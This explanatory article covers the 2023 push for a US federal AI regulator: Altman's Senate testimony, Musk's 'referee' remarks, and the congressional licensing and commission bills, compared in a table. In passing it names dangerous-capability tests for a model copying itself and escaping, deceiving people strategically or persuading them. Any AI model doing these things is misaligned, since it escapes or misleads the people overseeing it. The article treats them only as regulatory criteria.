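# The 2023 push for a US federal AI agency

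## What did Altman, Musk and others call for in 2023?

In 2023 several technology executives and members of Congress said that the United States needed a new federal agency to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), but Congress did not create one. The best known of them were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. The two asked for rather different things, and some news reports made Musk's request sound firmer than it was.

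The push followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, no federal agency had AI as its main job. Existing agencies dealt with AI within their own fields, an approach called sectoral regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could pursue a company for false claims about an AI product. Lending discrimination by a bank was illegal whether a clerk or a program made the decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, had drafted guidance on AI risk, but companies did not have to follow it.

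People who wanted "an agency" or "a commission" could mean different institutions. A federal agency is a government body that Congress empowers by statute to do things such as make rules, investigate companies and impose penalties. Many agencies sit inside a cabinet department, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. An independent commission, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), is also an agency, but several members with fixed terms run it, and Congress designs it to limit the president's control. An advisory commission is a temporary panel that studies a question and reports to Congress or the president, but has no power to regulate.

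Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House of Representatives with a degree in computer science, called for a dedicated AI agency in the New York Times on January 23, months before Altman did. In *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, Lieu (2023) argued partly from experience. His bill on police use of facial recognition had taken more than two years to write and dealt with only one application of AI, and he argued that Congress could not do that for every use. He said an agency would have experts on its staff, move faster than Congress and be able to reverse its own mistakes. He cited the FDA as a precedent, because Congress had set up a regulator for drugs even though, as with AI, nobody fully understands how a drug will act in millions of different bodies.

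Lieu wrote that going from almost no AI regulation to a new federal agency "would not pass Congress", so he proposed starting with an advisory commission. It would recommend which kinds of AI the agency should regulate, with self-driving cars an obvious candidate and smart toasters probably exempt. It would also recommend how to structure the agency and what standards it should apply.

### The Senate hearing of May 16

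Altman testified on May 16 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists thirteen senators as present, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Blumenthal began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of how companies build AI.

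In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above some threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Under licensing, a company needs a permit to develop or release a covered system, and the regulator can withdraw that permit. Altman did not say in the statement who the regulator would be.

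His written testimony was more cautious still. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" and incentives for companies to comply. The choice between the two matters because licensing would let the government refuse a model, while with registration it would only learn that the model exists. He also wanted a broad range of experts and organizations to help write the safety standards and keep them up to date, and he raised the possibility of joint oversight by several governments. He did not propose a new American agency in the document.

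Senators brought the agency into the discussion. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, asked which existing agency could handle the dangers the witnesses had described, and Marcus replied that a new one was probably necessary. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then took the idea to Altman. Graham said that statutes, lawsuits and agencies protect consumers from dangerous products. There were no statutes for AI, he said, and he wanted to know about the other two. He added that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too.

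Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham asked whether the simplest and most effective method was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". "We'd be enthusiastic about that," Altman answered. He also agreed that the agency should be able to take a license away. Graham valued this power as an incentive because a company that lost its license would be out of business. Montgomery disagreed about the agency.

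These were leading questions, but Altman also proposed an agency in answer to an open one. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman's first was an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could revoke the license, and would make sure that companies met safety standards. Second, he would build those standards around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. A model would have to pass these tests before deployment. Third, he would require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency to establish whether a model met the stated thresholds.

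The plan is coherent because the agency holds the legal power, the tests give it criteria for decisions, and the auditors check the company's results. The tests were its weak point in 2023. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee dated June 22, Altman (2023) described standardized evaluations for dangerous capabilities as something that OpenAI and other leading laboratories were still researching. An agency founded that summer would have had the authority to refuse a license before anyone had settled the standards a model had to meet.

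Kennedy asked Altman in writing what Congress should consider when drafting a law on AI. In his June reply, Altman supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields where licenses are normal, and suggested that license holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt up-to-date security. He did not propose a new agency in that answer, although it had been the first thing he suggested to Kennedy five weeks earlier.

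A call for licensing already goes much of the way toward a regulator, because somebody has to issue the licenses, so this should not be read as a retreat. But an existing department can issue licenses, and Altman's prepared texts left that possibility open. His firm commitment to a new agency comes from his spoken remarks.

### Whom the licenses would have covered

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said any law would need a section defining what it regulated, and asked Altman to try writing one on the spot. Altman described two ways to define it. The easier was a compute threshold, which would require a license for developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation. He noted that the threshold would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms, since a model just under it one year may match a model from well above it the year before.

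Altman preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, and said it would be harder to write but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he named the ability to manipulate or persuade people and the ability to help create new biological agents.

Altman wanted licenses for development as well as release. A development rule based on capabilities would need some way to forecast them, a difficulty the hearing did not address. It is much harder to know beforehand what a finished model can do than how much computation its training will use. Compute is a crude measure, but developers know the rough amount before a training run begins, so a regulator can ask for an application in advance.

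Altman wanted a much lighter regime for models below the line. He told Ossoff that the law should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use and change) or small-scale researchers. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said that it could slow American companies down while China moved ahead, and that it could impose a burden that OpenAI could carry but a smaller firm could not. The pressure, he said, "should be on us, it should be on Google" and on the few other companies in the lead. He thought that some rules should still apply to everybody else, because a smaller model can also cause great harm. In his June answers, he still left open how to define the covered models and how to spare small firms.

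Altman meant the licensing scheme for future AI systems. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not picture a licensing system for something as vast as AI, and she brought up a fake image of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread online. Altman replied that a labeling rule could deal with such images. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He added that getting there might take a long time.

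Altman wanted Congress to start early, but by his own account the models he wanted the agency to license did not exist yet. Much of the public did not hear this. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) ran under a headline that said an AI regulator was needed "ASAP".

Altman's examples do not fit this timing perfectly. Earlier in the hearing he had told Hawley that the power of AI models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. Marcus had mentioned a paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If the ability to persuade counts as a threshold, a regulator could have argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had already crossed it. That would have depended largely on how much persuasive ability the law specified, and Altman had warned Ossoff that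 he was answering off the cuff.

### Marcus's larger agency

Marcus wanted a bigger institution, and he wanted it sooner. He told Durbin that agencies such as the FTC and the FCC could help in some ways, but that the country probably needed "a cabinet level organization" because the risks were numerous, the field moved too fast for people who followed it part-time, and somebody had to coordinate the work. A cabinet-level body would be close to the president. Welch, who had his own bill, argued the same morning for an independent commission, and compared AI to the railroads and Wall Street before Congress created commissions to regulate them. Nobody at the hearing discussed which of these designs would regulate AI better.

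Marcus was more specific about the procedure, telling Kennedy that he wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the FDA's review of new drugs. He said that if a company was about to put a product in front of a hundred million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with authority to recall them, and public money for research on making AI trustworthy.

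He took the idea of a safety case from drug regulation. The company argues that its product's benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists examine the argument before the company gets its license. He gave Hirono the example of AutoGPT, a program by outside developers that let a language model write code and act on the internet with little supervision. Under his scheme, its makers would first have to satisfy a regulator about the cybersecurity risks.

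Marcus and Altman agreed warmly at the hearing, but their proposals were far apart. Altman wanted to require licenses based on how powerful a model was, and he expected the requirement to apply to later systems. Marcus wanted outside safety review based on how many people a product would reach. He could accept a release to a million or even ten million people without review, because problems would come to light while they were still small, but not to a hundred million. A hugely popular chatbot with modest abilities would therefore need a safety review under Marcus's proposal but might not need a license under Altman's.

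Altman and Marcus were closer on international oversight. Marcus had proposed a global AI agency in an essay for The Economist. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and thought American influence over the supply of advanced chips could help bring other countries in. Marcus said several times that designing agencies was not his specialty, and neither man told the senators how large the new body should be or who would appoint its head.

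### The September forum and Musk's "referee"

The idea came up again four months later, on September 13, when Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. His co-hosts were the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2023) described an all-day event open to the entire Senate. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 22 guests and more than 65 senators. The senators could not ask questions. Each guest had three minutes to speak, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion.

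Musk and Altman attended the closed AI forum, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates. The heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM also attended, according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023). Civil rights and labor groups were represented, but Miller estimated that about sixty percent of the guests came from well-known technology companies. Hawley stayed away and called the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

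In the most quoted moment, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and "every single person" raised a hand, he told Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Musk remembered "almost everyone". The difference hardly matters, because the question was so broad that people who wanted a powerful new licensing agency and people who wanted the FTC to carry on as before could all say yes. Miller reported that some guests called for a new agency, while others preferred to work through existing bodies such as NIST. Schumer said afterward that the agency was "one of the biggest questions we have to answer".

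The public learned about the discussion from official statements, leaks and comments to the press. According to Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, Musk told the senators inside the room that AI could do great good and could also destroy civilization. In his better-known comments to reporters outside, he said the key point was that "it's important for us to have a referee". Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* gives a fuller version, in which he compared AI companies to sports teams, whose games are better when someone makes sure the players obey the rules. CGTN (2023) reported this as a call for a regulator, which seems fair.

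The evidence that Musk called for a federal department of AI is weaker. The claim comes from a CNBC story, which Newsio (2023) reprinted, and Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* repeated it, crediting CNBC. The video clip gives a different impression. In the transcript in Grabien's *Elon Musk*, he says he does not know exactly what form it would take, "perhaps a Department of AI". He then says the country will probably get a separate AI regulator, comparable to the FAA or the FCC, "at some point", and confirms this when a reporter asks whether he really thinks so.

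Musk was predicting a regulator and suggesting a name for it. His models were also imprecise, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is part of the Department of Transportation, while the FCC is an independent commission. In other remarks that day, which OODA Loop summarized, he also named the Securities and Exchange Commission and observed that the country had created regulatory agencies before. Musk plainly favored regulation and expected a regulator, but he did not give the senators or the press a design for one, and nothing he said outside the forum was as definite as Altman's answer to Kennedy.

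He was in no rush either. Asked about Congress, he said it was "not yet" ready. He described a process in which a group would study the technology, propose rules, hear the industry's objections and work toward a consensus before the rules became binding. This resembles Lieu's plan for a study commission before an agency.

Musk had long held this position. In comments printed by Fortune (2017) in August 2017, he said that anything posing a risk to the public deserved "at least insight from the government". He distinguished insight from oversight, saying that officials should first understand what was going on and then decide which rules public safety required. He denied that he wanted to stop the development of AI. In March 2023 he went further and signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman rejected that approach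 at the May hearing, preferring safety standards and audits to a pause of fixed length. By the time of the forum Musk had his own AI company, xAI, which he had launched in July. He has since favored a smaller role for government. Fortune's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* describes his proposal that competing laboratories examine one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort.

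## What would the proposed bodies have been able to do?

Altman and Musk left the design of a regulator to Congress, where members proposed four designs between May and September 2023. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and Welch wanted a commission to regulate online platforms. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Graham wanted one that would also license the largest platforms. Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a body that would license AI developers. Lieu's bill would have set up an advisory commission to study what kind of regulator, if any, the country needed.

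### Bennet and Welch's platform commission

Bennet first proposed a platform commission in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. He and Welch introduced a new version on May 18, 2023, two days after Altman testified. Under U.S. Congress' *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), the president would have appointed five commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could have belonged to one party. Commissioners could not have held another job or had a financial interest in the companies they regulated. Senator Bennet's office's one-page description, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), cites the FDA, the FCC and the FAA as precedents. The commission would have looked most like the FCC. The bill did not restrict the president's power to fire a commissioner, so the commission's independence would have depended mainly on the fixed terms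 and the party limit.

The bill itself placed few direct duties on companies. The commission would write most of them, through binding rules, and it could demand "full and complete information" from any platform under its authority. The heaviest duties would fall on "systemically important" platforms, which are open to the public, operate across state lines, have a lot of engagement among their users and affect the whole country economically, socially or politically. Within 180 days of having three confirmed members, the commission would decide whether to make rules for these platforms on matters such as:

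- fairness and transparency in their algorithms, with outside audits
- public assessments of the risks from harmful content
- moving data from one service to another

It could decide against all of these, but the bill required a code for age-appropriate design for children within the same 180 days.

An 18-member Code Council would have helped to draft standards, with six members from the platforms, six from public interest groups, universities and similar organizations, and six technical experts. Once the commission started the process, the council would have between 180 and 360 days to vote on a proposal. The public would then have 45 to 90 days to comment, after which the commission could adopt, change or reject the proposal, giving its reasons. Only the commission could make rules, and it could do so without the council. The process would have given the commission technical advice and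 a public record, but it would have taken at least seven months to produce a standard.

If the commission believed that a company had broken the law or was going to, it could order the company to stop, to refrain, or to compensate victims, but it would need a court to enforce the order. A platform that knowingly violated the act would owe a fine of up to 15 percent of its global revenue for the previous year, and the commission would set the amount high enough to deter further violations. The bill also let injured people and state attorneys general sue. The clauses on those lawsuits mention violations of the commission's rules as well as of the act, but the clause on fines mentions only the act, so a company might have argued that it could not be fined for breaking a rule.

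On the commission's advice, the FTC or the Justice Department could also have blocked mergers involving systemically important platforms, even if the antitrust laws allowed them.

Bennet and Welch's bill would have authorized $100 million for fiscal year 2023, rising to $500 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The sponsors kept the schedule from their 2022 bill, so fiscal year 2023 was already more than half over when they introduced the new one.

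### How the 2023 version brought in AI

The 2022 bill already covered algorithms, but mainly those that choose what people see. The House version from May 2022 defined an "algorithmic process" as a computation that determines how a platform orders, recommends or withholds information (U.S. Congress, 2022). The 2023 bill extended the term to computations that make decisions or generate content. The sponsors also added a finding that generative AI threatens to magnify the harms that platforms cause. According to the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (Senator Bennet's office, 2023), the new version tasked the Code Council with proposing transparency and accountability standards for algorithms.

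The law firm Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) described audits and public risk assessments of algorithmic harms as part of the update. The requirement to audit algorithms was new. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022), from Senator Bennet's office, had already listed public risk assessments, along with the 15 percent cap on fines, but the update required the assessments to include harms from algorithms.

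These additions gave the commission less power over AI than they seem to, because its authority still covered only "digital platforms". The bill defined a platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary both for interactions between users and for interactions between users and either outside sellers or the service itself. Facebook does both, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT does not connect users with one another, so on a literal reading it is not a platform.

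The sponsors probably did not mean to leave chatbots out. The definition includes "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", which would make little sense otherwise, and the summary from Bennet's office has "or" where the bill has "and". A court might have accepted the looser reading. Even then, a chatbot without much engagement among its users could not count as systemically important, so the special rules on audits and risk assessments would not apply to it. The commission would have had to regulate it under its general power to make rules for platforms.

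Some developers would probably have escaped the commission's authority on either reading. A laboratory that used its own model only internally would not have been running an online service. A company that supplied a model to other businesses could have argued that its customers ran the platforms. The bill also exempted small platform businesses and left the Small Business Administration to define them. A large social media company would have found it harder to avoid regulation, since its AI features would have been part of a service that the commission plainly regulated.

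### Warren and Graham's licenses for dominant platforms

On July 27, Warren and Graham introduced S. 2597, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which also proposed a commission for online platforms. The commission would share enforcement of the law with the FTC and the Justice Department, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Senator Warren's office, 2023). The main difference from Bennet and Welch's bill was an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms. In *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (2023), Lenhart, a former technology adviser in the House, called the 158-page bill the first outline of the kind of licensing agency that Altman and Marcus had discussed in May.

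A platform would have needed the license after growing past a certain size, measured by monthly users and annual sales. Each year its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would have certified that the company was obeying the bill's rules. The office could have revoked the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed people and that the company had done nothing to correct. The office would have supervised businesses that were already very large, whereas Altman wanted an agency to examine models before release. Marcus's safety review also depended on a product's reach, but it would have come before wide release.

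The competition rules could have mattered as much to the AI industry as the licenses. They would have barred dominant platforms from favoring their own products or making customers buy one product to get another. Lenhart's examples were Google speeding up apps on Android phones if they used its language model, and requiring a company to buy cloud services before it could use the model. A ban on conflicts of interest might have gone further, forcing Google, Amazon and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses, which many AI developers depended on for computing power.

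The bill's definition of a platform included services that let users make "searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information". Lenhart thought this would probably cover generative AI tools, which seems likely, although a developer could have argued that its model composes answers rather than retrieving them. A chatbot below the size limit would not need a license, but its provider would still have to follow the privacy part of the bill, which applied to companies of any size. That part included a duty of care, which barred companies from designing a service in a way likely to cause physical, psychological or economic injury, among other harms. Companies would also have to reduce "heightened risks" from material on their platforms.

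Lenhart found two gaps in the bill that mattered for AI. It did not clearly apply to nonprofits, which build many open-source AI tools, and it did not require platforms to publish details of their training data or give outside researchers access. The commission's staff would have had sweeping powers to monitor companies, so the commission could have learned a good deal that was unavailable to the public.

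Lenhart wrote that many supporters of licensing would rather base it on risk than on company size, and require approval for tools used in areas such as hiring or facial recognition. The usual objection is that the cost of approval keeps new companies out of the market. Warren and Graham avoided that problem by requiring licenses only for the largest companies, but this meant a small company with a dangerous model would not have needed one.

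### Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing body

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley took the risk-based approach in their "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", an outline that Blumenthal's office published in early September. The framework proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Unlike Altman, the senators wanted licensing to cover GPT-4, which was already on the market.

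To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. The developer would apparently run the tests itself and the body would check its work, but the outline did not specify which tests a model had to pass. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted developers to submit analyses of whether a model could write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself or deceive people strategically. It also wanted the licensing body to examine how well a developer protected its model from theft. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that licensing AI firms would first require definitions of the key terms.

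The outline is somewhat unclear about how the permits would work. Companies would "register" with the body, and the "licensing requirements" would include registering information about their models. But the outline also attaches conditions to the license, so the senators evidently meant a permit that the body could refuse. They did not specify whether a licensed company would need permission again for each new model, which matters a great deal to a developer that releases several a year.

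The outline paired licensing with liability in court. People could sue AI companies whose systems violated their privacy or civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm. They would not have had to wait for the oversight body to act, though it could bring enforcement actions too. State attorneys general might have shared the enforcement work. Congress would clarify that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI.

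The outline also called for a public database of AI incidents, notice to people dealing with an AI system, limits on AI products for children, and export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. The body would have strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. The senators did not specify the number of members, how they would be appointed, the budget or the size of fines, leaving these details for a bill. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

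### Lieu's commission to study the question

Lieu introduced H.R. 4223 on June 20 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. In his office's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), Lieu said members of Congress should be humble about how much they did not know about AI. He also wanted the public to see the reasoning and information behind any recommendations. In January he had given a more political reason, that Congress would not pass a bill for a new agency right away.

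The U.S. Congress's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) proposed a commission of 20 members, 10 for each party. The Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and the Senate would each appoint three. The president would appoint the other eight, but would have to choose four of them from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders in Congress. Members would need a background in computing, civil society, industry and the workforce, or government, and none of these groups could hold a majority. This would have kept either AI companies or computer scientists from dominating the commission.

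The commission would review how existing agencies handled AI and recommend any new structure the government needed. The bill asked it to consider whether a body could oversee powerful general-purpose systems. It would also sort uses of AI by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. An interim report, with proposals for anything urgent, was due six months after all the members were appointed. The final report, due six months later, would recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework". A follow-up report would come a year after that, and the commission would close within 30 days of it. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Lieu introduced it and everyone had met the deadlines, the final report would have arrived by August 2024 and the commission would have closed by early September 2025.

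The commission proposed in Lieu's bill could not have made rules, fined anyone or issued subpoenas. Federal agencies would have had to answer its requests for information, but companies would not. If it could not get the documents or testimony it needed, it could only have notified the relevant committees of Congress and investigative authorities. The bill also had no funding clause. To keep the study from becoming an excuse for delay, Lieu included a statement that Congress could pass other AI laws in the meantime.

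### One model, five regulators

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model more capable than any before it. It will offer the model as a chatbot on its own website, where users do not talk to one another. The company has many millions of users but modest sales, somewhat like OpenAI in 2023. For each proposal, suppose also that Congress has enacted that proposal alone and the new body has started work.

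Altman's agency could refuse the company a license if the model was above the capability threshold and failed its tests. Blumenthal and Hawley's body could probably do much the same by checking the company's testing program before granting a license. If the company already had a license, the body's power over this release would depend on details the senators had not written.

Bennet and Welch's commission would first have to show that the chatbot was a platform. It could then demand the results of any tests the company had already run, but it could require new tests only if it had made a rule to that effect. With such a rule, it could order the company to hold back an untested model, because its orders could cover violations that had not happened yet. The commission might therefore have been able to stop a release without a license requirement, but it would have had to foresee the problem,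 finish the rule and be ready to defend its authority in court.

Warren and Graham's licensing office might have no authority over the release, since the company could well be too small to need a license. If Google released the same model, the office would have authority over Google's platform, but it could revoke the license only for repeated and serious misconduct, and a first release would hardly qualify. The duty of care would apply to both companies. Lieu's commission could invite the company to testify and put a warning in its next report.

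| Proposal | Require tests before release? | Block the release? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan | Yes, above a capability threshold | Yes, by refusing a license | Loss of the license; he did not propose fines |
| Bennet and Welch | Only under a new rule, and only if the chatbot is a platform | Only by an order to prevent a violation | Fines of up to 15 percent of global revenue |
| Warren and Graham | Not expressly, though the duty to reduce risks might imply it | Not a first release | Loss of a dominant platform's license; enforcement of the duty of care |
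| Blumenthal and Hawley | Yes, as a condition of the license | Probably, by refusing a license | Enforcement by the body, with no amounts given; lawsuits by victims |
| Lieu, Buck and Eshoo | No | No | None |

The two proposals most able to stop the model were therefore the two that nobody had written as a bill. Bennet and Welch, and Warren and Graham, had drafted bills to create a regulator, but they had started from the problems of large online platforms, where harm builds up over years and a regulator has time to correct a company.

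That approach could still work for a chatbot, which a company can take offline if ordered to. It would work badly if the company published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Fining the company or revoking its license would not remove the copies people had already downloaded, so a regulator would have to act before the release.

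## Who backed a new agency, who opposed it, and why?

Democrats supplied most of the support for a new agency in 2023. Bennet, Welch, Warren and Blumenthal backed proposals for a regulator, as did two Republicans, Graham and Hawley. Among technology companies, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted an agency to license the most capable models, while IBM and Google preferred to leave AI regulation to existing agencies.

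All four companies accepted some regulation, but senators could learn little from that about whether the companies wanted an agency. According to Hendrix, Durbin said at the May hearing that he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal had seen other industries praise rules in general and then object to every rule Congress proposed, although he thought these witnesses were sincere.

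### Slow laws and the failure on social media

Welch, who had served in both chambers, told the hearing it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology". Lieu had made the same argument in January, and both wanted a regulator that could revise its rules without a new law each time. Durbin said the Senate's job was to slow things down and take a harder look.

Kennedy was more worried about what Congress might do if it hurried. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members did not understand AI, and that this might not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and hurting the technology. An agency would only partly solve that problem, because experts would write the detailed rules but Congress would still have to decide what the agency could do and to whom. Kennedy did not reject an agency, though he told Marcus he was not sure he agreed with an FDA-style safety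 review. In September, Rounds was among the Republicans who warned that Congress was not ready to legislate, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators*. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought AI legislation could pass within a year.

Senators of both parties also felt they had already made this mistake with social media. Durbin recalled that the government had left a young industry alone and protected it from lawsuits, and listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the results. Graham described a mother who complains to a company three times that other users are bullying her child on its app. The company does not respond, the child commits suicide, and the family cannot sue.

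This history is a good argument for passing some law on AI but a weaker one for creating an agency, because Congress could have dealt with Graham's example by letting the family sue.

Bennet (2023) wrote to Schumer on September 19, six days after the first forum, that "this moment requires a new federal agency". He argued that an independent regulator could keep up with innovation and adapt its rules to new technology, and he recommended the commission that he and Welch had proposed. At a Brookings Institution panel in late October, he said that the effort "can't just be about AI" and had to deal with the failure to regulate social media, as TechTarget's *Senators defend new federal agency for tackling big tech* reported.

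Bennet, Welch, Warren and Graham endorsed a new agency in a joint letter to Schumer on January 23, 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), without choosing between the two competing bills they had written. They argued that "piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed" and that it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI" when the same companies were already harming children, privacy and competition. That was a reasonable view of the industry, but it made the request much broader. Schumer had held the forums to prepare for AI legislation, and the senators were asking for a regulator for all of Big Tech.

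### One regulator or many

Montgomery of IBM was the only witness in May who argued against a new agency. She wanted "precision regulation", in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would cover the uses that could do the most harm. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and would also have to test high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public. She pointed out that discrimination laws already applied to companies that relied on AI.

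Graham pressed Montgomery on whether AI needed an agency. When she said that Congress should build on what was already in place, he replied that there was no agency in place. She agreed that no agency regulated the technology, but when he asked whether there should be one, she said, "I don't think so." She acknowledged that some AI tools might need a license. Graham told her he could not understand how "the most transformative technology maybe ever" could do without an agency.

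Montgomery explained her reasons more fully to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. She did not want setting up an agency to delay action on existing risks, and current regulators had said they could act within their own fields. Coons answered that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery seems to have agreed, although the rush transcript runs their words together. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, made a similar complaint at the Brookings panel, describing how he had tried to run the agency in the digital era under a 1934 statute.

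Coons and Wheeler were right that existing arrangements were inadequate, but Congress could have given the FTC or the FCC more money and a modern statute. To justify a new agency, its supporters also had to show that it would do better than a stronger FTC.

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, got a partial concession from Montgomery. He said that Congress had created several agencies to regulate cars, and asked if she could imagine needing a nimble agency for AI as well as the existing ones. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency, she replied that Congress should have the "skills and resources in place" to regulate uses of AI and understand emerging risks, and finished with "So, yes." She did not go as far as requesting an agency. When Welch asked the witnesses soon afterward about the dangers of creating one, Montgomery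 returned to the need to hold companies accountable for the harm they were already causing.

Booker's car example supports Montgomery's position at least as well as his own, because no single agency handles everything to do with cars. Booker named the Environmental Protection Agency and two separate safety regulators.

Hirono raised a more serious problem with Montgomery's approach of regulating uses of AI. She said the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud, and she did not see how regulators could distinguish the two under such rules. Rules for uses work well when a bank or hospital has chosen what to do with an AI system and already has a regulator. They help less with a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot know everything customers will do with it.

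In a June filing to the Commerce Department, Google argued for relying on existing agencies. It proposed a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which NIST would advise each industry's regulators, "rather than a 'Department of AI'". Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes Google's reasoning that AI would raise different issues in banking, health care and other regulated industries, whose regulators already knew their fields. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, also said that regulators had to understand the "unique nuances" of each area, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*.

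The weak point was the hub, NIST, which has no power to enforce anything, as the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* noted. A model that fell outside every regulated industry might therefore have had no regulator. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, told the Commerce Department that the FTC was the best-suited body to take charge of AI accountability. Its filing shows that people could oppose a new agency, or at least not want one, and still favor strict enforcement.

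Business groups wanted less regulation. In its filing to the Commerce Department, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) supported existing laws, voluntary use of NIST's guidance and different rules for different industries. It had "strong apprehensions" about any requirement for outside audits, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and might push small companies to merge or stay out of the market. It also wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law before doing anything about AI. Congress had failed to pass one for years, so that order could have delayed AI legislation indefinitely.

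The Chamber complained that too many government bodies were working on AI separately and might produce a patchwork of guidelines. It wanted the existing agencies to coordinate and did not discuss a new one. The four senators had a similar worry but wanted a single regulator instead. In their January letter, they warned that "parceling out oversight to various agencies" would leave gaps for very large companies to exploit.

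The senators' letter cited the FDA, the FCC and the FAA, the same precedents as Bennet's summary of the commission bill. In each case, the senators wrote, Congress had responded to a complex new industry by creating a specialized agency. But Google argued that AI would spread through every industry, including those that already had a regulator. The precedents suit the handful of companies that develop general-purpose models much better than they suit the thousands of banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use those models.

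### Microsoft's division of labor

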